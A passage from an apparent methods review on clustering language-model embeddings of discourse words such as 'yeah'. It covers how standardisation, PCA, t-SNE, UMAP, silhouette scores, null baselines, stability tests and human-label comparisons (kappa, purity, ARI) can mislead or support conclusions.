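Standardising is the most common of these, and it can badly obscure real clusters. Suppose the dominant dimension varies so much because it separates two equal groups, one at +50 and the other at −50. The squared distance is typically 2 × 767 = 1,534 between two members of the same group and 1,534 + 100² = 11,534 between members of different groups, so a typical silhouette score is 1 − √(1,534/11,534), or about 0.64. Standardising moves the groups to +1 and −1, which reduces the squared distance between members of different groups to 1,538 and the score to about 0.001. The groups are still distinct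 in that dimension, but k-means is unlikely to find them.

Something like this may explain why Qwen-3's silhouette score for "well" fell so sharply after standardising and PCA in the backchannel study. Whether useful information was lost depends on what the dominant dimensions represented. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the dimensions with the highest variance responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. If the same is true of Qwen-3, the high score for "well" may have reflected the word's position, and standardising may have removed irrelevant information.

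A dominant dimension can distort distances and still be necessary for the model to perform well. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes research in which disabling such dimensions made models significantly worse at filling in hidden words and at other tasks. However, Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

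Standardising the vectors usually helps in comparisons between different words. It brought cosine similarities closer to people's ratings of word similarity in almost every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, so part of the middle layers' apparent advantage had come from a few dominant dimensions. A researcher who chooses a layer before rescaling the vectors might therefore have chosen a different one after.

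The evidence on removing top components is more mixed. Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each of the 19 models, then measured how well cosine similarity matched human labels for pairs of sentences. In the nine models where one dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information.

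Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine distance, a popular alternative, doesn't solve the problem of dominant dimensions. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the two measures put pairs in the same order. In Parupudi's tests, a rank-based measure beat cosine by 0.053 in the nine models with a dominant dimension, whereas Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

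These tests all concern similarity between words or sentences, and changes to the vectors that improve results on them can hurt clustering. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that vectors can't both form distinct clusters and vary equally in all directions. They adjusted sets of vectors step by step to make them easier to classify, and the silhouette scores rose as the variance became less even across directions.

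Their claim is too general, since four tight groups at the corners of a square have equal variance in both dimensions but a silhouette score near 1. It holds when there are far fewer groups than dimensions, as in any study of "yeah". The centres of k groups differ in at most k − 1 directions, so the separation between two groups adds variance along a single direction, and evening out the variance shrinks the vectors along that direction.

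### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work

PCA first subtracts the average vector. It then finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the first several of these directions, called components, perhaps 2 or 100, and discards the rest. If the researcher doesn't standardise the dimensions beforehand, the first component in the example above will be essentially the dominant dimension. PCA can also discard a consistent difference that adds little variance, as discussed in a later section.

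Two principal components are rarely enough to represent language embeddings. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. The first two components captured 6.6% of the variance, and groups were hard to make out in the plot. Their t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed many groups with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

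t-SNE doesn't try to preserve all distances. It converts the distance d_ij between vectors i and j into a weight that describes how strongly j counts as a neighbour of i:

p_j|i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²), summed over k ≠ i

The width σ_i determines how far the neighbourhood of i extends. The researcher sets it indirectly through the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have. Formally, the algorithm adjusts σ_i until

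perplexity = 2^H_i, where H_i = −Σ_j p_j|i log₂ p_j|i

If 30 other points have equal weight as a point's neighbours and the rest have none, the perplexity is 30, a common default. The choice of perplexity matters for rare functions. Freeman and colleagues found 57 reluctant uses of "yeah", so at a perplexity of 100, the neighbours of each one must include many uses with other functions, however distinct the reluctant uses are.

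The algorithm then averages the two directions, p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n for n points, and defines similar weights for the positions y in the plot:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

L = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to L, so the algorithm strongly penalises placing close neighbours far apart. It penalises placing distant points close together much less. During the first few hundred steps, most programs multiply the p values by a constant such as 12, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps. This is called early exaggeration. The final plot can depend on the starting positions, because the algorithm may stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, even if a very different one would be better.

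Like t-SNE, UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, it differs mainly in its stronger attraction, which makes the groups more compact. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the two methods as part of one spectrum, which a researcher can move along by changing t-SNE's exaggeration setting. Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP plots is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods.

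### The same picture from strong and weak clusters

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot can't show how distinct the original groups were. This follows from the formula for p_j|i, where adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the weights and the plots the algorithm can converge to stay the same.

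Suppose the squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 4 between the groups. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, which lowers the score to 1 − √(101/104), or about 0.015, but leaves the plot unchanged. One can construct such data by giving each point its own new dimension, with the value √50 for that point and 0 for all others. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two points.

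The general theorem covers any dataset, any division into groups of at least two points, and any perplexity. For every fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset with ε times the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. Even a plot with a silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to 0. Bergam and colleagues also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's. In UMAP plots, the impostor's clusters were in different positions but looked just as distinct. When PCA is applied first, the possible t-SNE plots are no longer exactly the same, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

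The impostors preserve the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. A plot with clear groups is therefore some evidence that the vectors differ systematically, which the first section called presence. It is poor evidence of prominence, because it can't show whether that difference is large compared with the other differences among the vectors.

Topics and other unrelated variation can act much like the constant, because in many dimensions they add a similar amount to most squared distances. t-SNE largely removes such variation, which can be useful, but the silhouette score does not. This may be why context sharpened the borders between expressions in Wang and colleagues' English plots but lowered the silhouette scores within each expression.

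The same cancellation also causes the opposite problem, in which nearly identical data give different plots. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two plots t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes. Adding the same enormous constant to all the squared distances behind both plots produces such datasets, because it makes the original differences tiny by comparison. In a demonstration with 200 points, changes of at most 1% produced very different plots.

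These datasets are artificial, and small random changes won't usually have such an effect, but a change as ordinary-looking as adding the average point can. The researchers drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added a single point at the overall average, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. Adding the average "yeah" vector to mark the centre of a plot may therefore change the rest of the plot.

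### When real clusters appear, and when they don't

Other mathematical results support t-SNE. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that it very probably separates all the clusters under three conditions:

- The squared distances within each cluster are nearly equal.
- Those between clusters are larger by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.
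- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of members.

Freeman and colleagues' six categories of "yeah" would just meet the last condition, with 48 members in the smallest and a minimum of 41.

This guarantee is consistent with the impostor result because the required margin can be very small. For round clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the radius of each cluster is about √d. In 768 dimensions, the centres would be about 5 apart and the radius about 28, giving a silhouette score of roughly 0.009. PCA and random projection to two dimensions would merge such clusters. Arora and colleagues present this sensitivity to small separations as a strength, which it is for discovering faint groups, but it makes the plot misleading as evidence that the groups are distinct.

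The proof covers only the early exaggeration stage, with a much larger multiplier than programs use. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, instead studied the best possible value of the objective. When points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere and σ is the same for every point, the best arrangement puts nearly all of them in almost the same place. Programs may often produce useful plots partly because they stop before reaching that arrangement. The theory is still incomplete, and *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that in practice t-SNE can also show clusters that aren't in the data.

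t-SNE can also miss real clusters. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found five datasets in which points had many more close neighbours inside their own cluster than outside it, yet the plots showed no major clusters. One dataset consisted of 120,024 radar profiles of forests, which t-SNE displayed as a diamond of many small pieces. Varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 didn't help in the three datasets where they tried it. Better optimisation often lowered L without revealing the clusters, while another method showed them clearly even though its plots had a higher L, so the problem seems to be the objective itself.

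Yang and colleagues also checked seven datasets against the conditions of the 2018 proof, and no dataset met all of them. None of the five counterexamples involved language, and four had fewer than 30 dimensions, so it's hard to say how often t-SNE misses clusters in embeddings. Still, a plot of "yeah" with no visible clusters is weak evidence that no groups exist.

De Bodt and colleagues nevertheless defend these plots as a way to explore data. They have used their own plots to find clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites research that rates t-SNE and UMAP best for spotting clusters by eye and PCA unsuitable. It also warns that analysts often misread the distances between clusters, which neither t-SNE nor UMAP preserves.

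A researcher studying "yeah" can usefully colour the points in such a plot by speaker, conversation or position in the turn. If one colour fills a whole group, that variable may explain the grouping and should be tested. Extreme points are harder to spot. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. PCA is therefore the better choice for finding faulty transcripts or other errors that produce unusual vectors.

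### Repeating the analysis in several spaces

Clustering should use the original vectors or a linear projection such as PCA. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering points in a two-dimensional plot, because the algorithm will pick up the plot's distortions. Some researchers have had promising results clustering in UMAP spaces of 5 to 10 dimensions, but the review calls for more work to validate this.

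No single space is clearly right, so it's best to choose a few in advance. A reasonable set is the original vectors, the standardised vectors, and PCA to 50 and 100 components, with and without standardising. The number of clusters, or the rule for choosing it, should be the same in each. The researcher should also report how much of the variance among the "yeah" vectors is in the largest dimension, and how much PCA keeps. If 100 components keep 95% of the variance before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, the two scores cover different portions of the vectors, and a rise may come from what PCA discarded.

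The size of an effect normally varies from one space to another. If the effect changes direction, the conclusion is unsupported unless the researcher gave a reason beforehand to trust one space over the others. The claim that fine-tuning made Qwen-3's clusters more distinct when the model had context is unsupported because the scores rose after PCA but fell in the original dimensions. For LLaMA-3 and BERT, the scores rose in both spaces.

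## Choosing the number of clusters and reading the score

After choosing a space, the researcher must choose a clustering algorithm and usually the number of clusters. Many studies, including the backchannel study, run k-means with several values of k and keep the value with the highest silhouette score. This procedure always returns at least two clusters, and the score can be high even when the data contain no separate groups.

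### What each algorithm looks for

K-means tries to make the following total as small as possible, where m_k is the average of the vectors in cluster C_k:

Σ_k Σ_{i in C_k} ‖x_i − m_k‖²

Chen and Witten (2022) explain in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* that finding the smallest possible total usually takes too much computation. Programs instead stop at a solution that no further step improves. That solution depends on the starting centres, so researchers normally run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total. Because each vector joins its nearest centre, the boundary between two clusters is always flat, which suits round groups of similar width. Squaring the distances gives outliers a lot of influence. One vector at distance 10 from its centre adds as much to the total as 100 vectors at distance 1.

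Hierarchical clustering builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters. The user chooses how to measure the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, so it can follow a long, curved group, but it can also join two separate groups when a few vectors lie between them. Ward's method, which Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT, tends to give clusters similar to those from k-means, because both methods are designed to keep the total squared distance from vectors to their cluster means small. The user then cuts the tree at a chosen height or number of clusters.

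DBSCAN finds dense regions instead. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Any point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Other points join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core points, and the algorithm labels the rest as noise. HDBSCAN uses all radii and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them, so its clusters can differ in density.

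| Method | Shapes it suits | Outliers | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Round, similar width | Join the nearest cluster and pull its centre | k |
| Hierarchical, Ward | Compact | Join a cluster | Where to cut the tree |
| Hierarchical, single linkage | Long or curved | Often form tiny clusters | Where to cut the tree |
| DBSCAN | Any, of similar density | Labelled as noise | Radius, minimum neighbours |
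| HDBSCAN | Any, of varying density | Labelled as noise | Minimum cluster size |

Only the density-based methods can return no clusters, which they do by labelling every point as noise. DBSCAN can also return a single cluster, but the usual Python version of HDBSCAN does so only if the user turns that option on.

But density is hard to measure in many dimensions. If 768 independent dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of the distances between points lie between 37 and 41. With a radius of 35, hardly any point has a neighbour, and with a radius of 43, nearly all points are neighbours. Distances between real embeddings vary more because their dimensions are correlated, but researchers still often reduce the number of dimensions before using these methods. They should also report how many points the algorithm labelled as noise, because leaving those points out of the silhouette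 score usually raises it.

### A high score from an evenly filled line

K-means returns k groups even when the data has none, and the silhouette score can't correct this. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, note that the score is defined only for two or more clusters. Choosing the k with the highest score therefore always gives at least two clusters, even if the data has none.

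One might hope that the best score would at least be low in such a case. Suppose points fill a line evenly from 0 to 1, and k-means with k = 2 cuts it in the middle. For a point x in the lower half, the average distance to the other points in that half is

a = 2x² − x + 0.25

and the average distance to the points in the upper half is

b = 0.75 − x

The silhouette score of the point is 1 − a/b. It is 0.67 at the end of the line, 0.75 at x = 0.25, and 0 at the cut. Its average over the lower half is about 0.63, and by symmetry the average over the upper half is the same. Many researchers would read 0.63 as a sign of clear groups, even though the line has no gaps.

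The average score falls as k increases, from 0.59 for three equal pieces to 0.57 for four and 0.53 for fifteen, so a search from k = 2 to 15 would return k = 2. In the backchannel study, the best k was 2 in three quarters of the published results. Data with two real groups could produce that pattern, but so could data spread continuously along one main direction.

The older "elbow" rule has the same weakness. The total that k-means minimises tends to fall as k grows, and the point where the fall levels off is supposed to mark the right k, an idea Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe as statistical folklore. On the evenly filled line, going from one cluster to two removes 75% of the one-cluster total, a third cluster removes another 14%, and a fourth only 5%. The curve therefore bends at two or three clusters, even though the line contains no clusters.

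### The same cut in many dimensions

If the points instead fill a cube evenly in 100 dimensions, and the cut still divides the first dimension in the middle, the squared distance is typically 16.54 between two points on the same side and 16.79 between points on opposite sides. The score is roughly 1 − √(16.54/16.79), or 0.007. In 768 dimensions it is about 0.001. As with the varied topics in the earlier calculation, variation unrelated to the cut is much larger than the difference between the two sides.

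A score of 0.1 would therefore be remarkable in 768 equally noisy dimensions, while a score of 0.6 is no evidence of groups when the points lie on a line. But the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which case applies. In the earlier example with one dominant dimension, splitting the data at the middle of that dimension gives a score of about 0.44 even if its values are spread evenly.

The scores may also have risen after fine-tuning because training concentrated the variance of the "uh-huh" vectors in fewer directions, which raises the silhouette score even if no groups form. To rule this out, a researcher needs to compare each score, before and after fine-tuning, with the score of unclustered data that has the same number of dimensions and the same covariance (the variances of the dimensions and the correlations between them).

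### Rare functions and the preference for few clusters

Even when real groups exist, the silhouette score is often highest at a k that is too small. Teng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, explain that splitting the data further reduces a, because clusters get tighter, but also reduces b, because the nearest other cluster is now closer. If the groups are only moderately separate, the drop in b can outweigh the drop in a. The problem is worst for small groups next to a large one, and the large group dominates the overall score because that score is an average over points.

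They simulated networks with a known number of groups and chose k by the silhouette score, with 200 runs per setting. This method usually gave the right number when the groups were distinct and equal in size. When one group held 80% of the nodes and two others held 10% each, it often merged the two small groups. The functions of "yeah" that Freeman and colleagues counted are about as unequal in frequency. The simulations used networks rather than embeddings, but the argument about a and b applies to any distances.

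Finding the right number of clusters doesn't guarantee that the items are grouped correctly either. In one setting with 240 nodes, choosing k by the score gave the correct number in roughly 85% of runs, but the clusters' agreement with the true groups averaged only about 0.68 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 1 is a perfect match.

The silhouette score also penalises groups that aren't round. Two interlocking crescents score higher when each is cut into pieces than when each is kept whole. Using the score to choose between k-means and DBSCAN therefore biases the choice against DBSCAN, whose advantage is finding such shapes.

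### Simulating data without clusters

The most direct remedy is to run the whole analysis on artificial data that have no groups. For a study of "yeah" after PCA, the procedure could be:

1. Keep one copy of each identical vector, since repetition inflates the real score.
2. Draw the same number of artificial vectors, taking each component from a normal distribution with that component's observed variance. PCA components are uncorrelated, so this reproduces the covariance.
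3. Run the same search over k on the artificial vectors and record the highest score.
4. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of artificial scores at least as high as the real one, divided by 1,000.

Step 3 has to include every choice that the researcher made by looking at the score, such as the choice of layer.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, used a procedure of this kind to re-examine a prominent claim that depression has four subtypes, each with its own pattern of brain connectivity. They applied the original method to 187 other patients and got their best silhouette score, 0.34, with three clusters. They then clustered samples of 187 points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters, with the same covariance as the patient data. About 19% of these samples scored at least as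 high, so 0.34 was no evidence of subtypes. The original study had not run this test, but it used different patients, so the result weakens its claim without refuting it.

Real data can pass this test. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* reports silhouette scores for two and three clusters that were higher than expected under a normal distribution with matching covariance, in the first set of patients and in a replication set. Because both values of k passed, the test supported some kind of structure but did not settle the number of groups.

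A common shortcut for building the baseline is to shuffle each dimension separately across the examples. Shuffling keeps the values in each dimension but destroys the correlations between dimensions, which can make the baseline far too easy to beat. Suppose each example has the same value in all 100 dimensions, and these values are evenly spread across the examples. The data lie on a line and score 0.63 when cut in the middle, but after shuffling they fill a 100-dimensional cube, where such a cut scores 0.007.

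The normal distribution is also only one model of unclustered data. Points that follow a bell curve along a line score about 0.55 when cut in the middle, compared with 0.63 for points spread evenly along it. A large sample of evenly spread points would therefore clearly beat the normal baseline without containing any groups. *Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes within major psychiatric disorders* takes this objection further, arguing that null models for clustering are futile because there is no universal definition of a cluster. That goes too far, because a score that fails to beat a bell curve gives no reason to believe in groups under any definition. But the objection does show that beating the baseline isn't enough to establish groups. A researcher whose score does so should also check for a gap, for instance by plotting the vectors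 along the line between the two cluster centres. That plot needs its own comparison with the artificial data, because the direction comes from k-means.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built a baseline into the choice of k. Let W_k be the total that k-means minimises. The gap statistic is

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k

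where E* is the average over simulated data without clusters. The gap is large when k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit the simulated data. Unlike the silhouette, it has a value at k = 1, so it can return the answer "one cluster".

According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard program in the statistical language R rotates the data with PCA and draws the simulated points evenly from a box with the same range in each direction. The rule that Tibshirani and colleagues proposed picks the smallest k for which

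Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s_{k+1}

Here, s is the standard error from the simulations. On the evenly filled line, the simulated data have the same shape as the real data, so the gap is close to 0 for every k and the rule will usually choose k = 1. Unlike the original proposal, the program by default uses plain distances instead of squared ones and a different rule for picking k, so a study should state which version it used.

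The gap statistic's box can be a poor baseline for embeddings because one extreme vector stretches it and leaves much of it empty. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) notes that the gap statistic, like the silhouette, has difficulty with clusters of unusual shapes and unequal sizes.

### Stable clusters and narrow intervals

Another approach is to check whether the clusters stay the same when the data change slightly. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. For each number of clusters k, the researcher draws many subsamples, clusters each one, and measures how well pairs of clusterings agree on the points they share. The researcher then chooses the k with the highest agreement. Agreement tends to fall as k grows, even in data without groups, so some versions divide it by the agreement found in simulated data.

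The evenly filled line also passes this test. The best way to divide it in two is to cut it in the middle, so every large subsample gives almost the same cut. Von Luxburg describes a general proof that, with enough data, an ideal k-means that always finds the lowest total is stable for any k with a single best solution, even if that k is wrong. She adds that real programs behave differently because they can get stuck on a worse solution. If the data contain two distinct groups and k is 3, about half of the runs split the first group and half split the second. Instability can therefore show that k is too large, but stability is only weak evidence that groups exist.

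John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found that consensus clustering, a popular method that selects k by stability, favoured large values of k and produced many false positives. They added simulated reference data to correct this.

A bootstrap interval has the same limitation. To compute one, the researcher resamples the examples many times with replacement and recalculates the silhouette score each time. With 2,000 points on the evenly filled line, the 95% interval would extend only about 0.01 either side of 0.63. The interval measures how much the score would vary between samples from the same source, and that source has no groups. More data would only make the interval narrower. The researcher can usefully compare the interval with the scores of the simulated data, which would also lie around 0.63 if those data were spread in the same way.

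Cluster stability varies a great deal in practice. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly split a range of standard datasets or added noise to them, then compared the results of popular methods. The ARI between different clustering algorithms on the same data was mostly around 0.5. Even ordinary k-means and k-means++, which differ only in how they choose the starting centres, reached just 0.81. No algorithm was the most stable on every dataset. After dimension reduction with methods such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, agreement between methods was again mostly about 0.5. In one set of breast cancer data, the resulting clusters were moderately stable but had no relation to the known classes. All the datasets were tables of measurements, so the figures may differ for language embeddings.

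A stability test can also miss real groups, depending on the embedding. *Label-free multi-metric pipeline for reproducible clustering of single-cell RNA-seq cell types* tested a resampling rule on simulated cells. The rule correctly rejected all 20 datasets without groups, both with PCA and with a neural-network embedding. It accepted all 16 datasets that had groups with PCA, but only 12 with the neural-network embedding, and found the right k in 7 of those 12.

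### Comparing scores between embeddings

Biologists have recently had to reconsider comparing embeddings by silhouette score, a practice that resembles comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning. They measure gene activity in single cells, often in several laboratories, and then compute an embedding that should remove differences between laboratories while keeping differences between cell types. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in *Nature* journals alone that used the silhouette score to judge whether the laboratory differences were gone.

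They object that the score was designed for choosing k within a single embedding. It rewards compact, round clusters, but an embedding can separate the cell types equally well with clusters of another shape. In data from human breast tissue, the version that measures laboratory differences ranked the worst embedding first. The version that measures cell types gave the expected order there, but in other data it gave a poor embedding almost the same score as the uncorrected data. The ARI, which compares clusters with known cell types, ranked the embeddings reliably.

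Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the backchannel study, because Wang and colleagues scored groups that k-means had made, while the biologists scored groups defined by labels, which can have very irregular shapes. But both studies compared scores across embeddings, and fine-tuning can make clusters rounder or tighter without making them correspond better to function.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

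An ordinary significance test on the difference between two clusters' averages can't show that the clusters are really separate. The test assumes that someone defined the groups before seeing the data, but k-means uses the data to choose groups that differ. With 100 points on the evenly filled line, the averages of the two halves are about 0.25 and 0.75, roughly 17 standard errors apart, so the p-value is practically zero even though the points form no separate groups.

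Chen and Witten show that clustering half of the data and testing on the other half doesn't solve this. Before testing the second half, the researcher must assign its points to the clusters by their position, which recreates the difference the test is supposed to detect.

Chen and Witten solve this by comparing the observed difference only with datasets that would have led k-means to the same clusters at every step. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4.37 apart. If these clusters are moved closer together or further apart and nothing else changes, k-means finds the same clusters only when the distance is above 3.59. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4.37, given that it is above 3.59 and that the true averages are equal. In simulations without real differences, this test gave false positives at the intended rate, while the ordinary test gave far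 too many. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the method to more than two clusters at once. *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) builds a significance test into hierarchical clustering.

Embeddings of "yeah" don't fit the assumptions of Chen and Witten's test very well. The test assumes that examples are independent and that noise is normally distributed with the same known variance in every dimension. But a single speaker may contribute dozens of examples, and embeddings vary much more in some dimensions than in others. The test also checks only whether the groups' true averages differ, not whether there is a gap between the groups. If uses of "yeah" ranged smoothly from firm to hesitant, the two ends would have different averages, and the test could rightly give a small p-value even though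 there was no boundary between them.

An ordinary statistical test is valid if it compares the clusters on something that wasn't used to form them, such as the pitch of each "yeah" in the recording, and accounts for repeated examples from the same speaker.

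## Comparing clusters with human labels and simpler explanations

K-means doesn't use linguists' judgements of what a speaker was doing, so human labels of function can provide a fair test of its clusters. The backchannel study had no such labels. Even clusters that match the labels well need further checks, because function tends to correlate with wording, position and other features that could produce the same groups.

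### Labelling without seeing the clusters

The researcher first draws a random sample of uses, large enough to include the rarer functions. If reluctant uses of "yeah" are as rare as Freeman and colleagues found, a sample of 40 would contain about one, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about 23.

At least two annotators then label every use independently and in random order. They have the recording and the surrounding conversation but no information about the clusters, because an annotator who knows that a "yeah" came from the supposed backchannel cluster may label it a backchannel when unsure. Annotators also need written definitions and some practice on examples outside the sample. In *Topics in the Study of the Pragmatic Functions of Phonetic Reduction* (2024), the second annotator applied vague definitions more loosely than the first. Marking uncertainty and grabbing the turn were strongly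 associated with phonetic reduction in the first annotator's labels but only weakly in the second's.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one function is very common. If two annotators each label 75% of uses as agreement, but do so at random, they will still match on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

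If these annotators actually match on 80% of uses, κ is (0.8 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47.

Published kappa values are often not much higher. For *Annotation of Communicative Functions of Short Feedback Tokens in Switchboard*, two raters discussed the categories and examples, then separately labelled 1,124 responses while listening to the conversations. They could give two labels when undecided. Their labels matched exactly in 69.3% of cases and overlapped in 86.8%. Kappa was 0.48, or 0.51 with half credit for partial matches. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.59 and calls it relatively low.

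These two schemes also define their subject differently. The Switchboard scheme has a category for "yeah" as an answer to a yes/no question, while the other doesn't count answers to explicit questions as feedback. A researcher should therefore choose the scheme before seeing the clusters, to avoid picking whichever matches them better.

Some uses will remain ambiguous. Of the 330 occurrences of "yeah" labelled in Switchboard, 188 encouraged the other person to continue, 61 expressed agreement, and 65 could have been either. Sorahi and colleagues had two experts discuss ambiguous uses of "look" until they agreed. This gives each use a single label, which the measures below require, but the researcher should calculate kappa from the labels given before the discussion. Repeating the comparison without the ambiguous uses also helps.

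### Why 75% purity can be a weak match

Suppose the annotators have labelled 40 uses of "yeah", which k-means has divided into two clusters.

| | Agreement | Backchannel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Cluster 2 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

*How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) points out that cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 1" has no correct label to compare it with. Purity, which is the same as the many-to-one accuracy used earlier for parts of speech, solves this by labeling each cluster with its most common function. Here, purity is (15 + 15) / 40 = 75%.

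That is less impressive than it sounds, since dividing these 40 uses at random into two groups of 20 would give an average purity of about 56%. One function usually has a small majority in each group by chance. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% when every use has its own cluster. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) raises a similar concern about its own precision scores, because its method produced more clusters than the expected number of senses.

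The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance by counting pairs:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a function, and E is the number expected by chance. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a function.

The 40 uses form 780 pairs. A cell with 15 uses contains 105 pairs and a cell with 5 contains 10, so S = 105 + 10 + 10 + 105 = 230. Each cluster of 20 contains 190 pairs, so 380 pairs share a cluster, and by the same calculation 380 share a function. This gives E = 380 × 380 / 780 ≈ 185.1 and M = 380, so

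ARI = (230 − 185.1) / (380 − 185.1) ≈ 0.23

If the researcher shuffled the labels many times, only about 4 shuffles in 1,000 would give a table at least this uneven. So the match is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak, with a quarter of the uses in the wrong cluster. A low p-value therefore shouldn't replace the ARI, which measures how closely the clusters match the labels.

*On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) gives a rough idea of what a very low ARI means. Its experiment shuffled or replaced some of the correct labels in many datasets, and an ARI below 0.05 corresponded to changing over 80% of the labels. Agreement between annotators is another benchmark. If the table above compared two annotators' labels for the same uses, their ARI would also be 0.23, and clusters could hardly be expected to match either annotator much better.

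ARI also has a weakness, because it penalises distinctions finer than those in the human labels. If four clusters of 10 each contained only one function, purity would be 100% but ARI only 0.48. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) states the standard assumption that the human classes capture all meaningful structure, so any further subdivision is unnecessary. That assumption is doubtful for "yeah", since one cluster might contain enthusiastic agreement and another routine agreement. Researchers should publish the whole table along with both measures.

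### Singlish particles

Foo and Ng (2024), in *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation*, compared clusters with labels for three particles in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Speakers add these particles to an utterance to convey attitude. "He fainted meh?", for example, expresses both surprise and disbelief. Foo and Ng chose two functions for each particle, as mutually exclusive as possible:

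- "lah": friendliness or hostility
- "meh": disagreement or surprise
- "hor": softening a remark or asking for agreement

Their baseline was SingBERT, a version of BERT further trained on Singaporean online forums. They trained two more versions on transcribed speech and text messages. One learned to identify the next utterance in a dialogue, and ranked the right one first among ten candidates 48.3% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The other learned to tell which of the three particles was missing from an utterance, with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 33% by guessing.

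To isolate a particle's contribution, they computed

R = V − V′

where V is the vector for the original utterance and V′ is the vector after a mask token has replaced the particle. The mask keeps the other words in their original positions, which avoids one drawback of deleting the particle. They tried this with the vector at the particle's position and with the sentence vector. For SingBERT, subtraction made a large difference, raising the silhouette score from −0.022 for the ordinary word vectors to 0.436.

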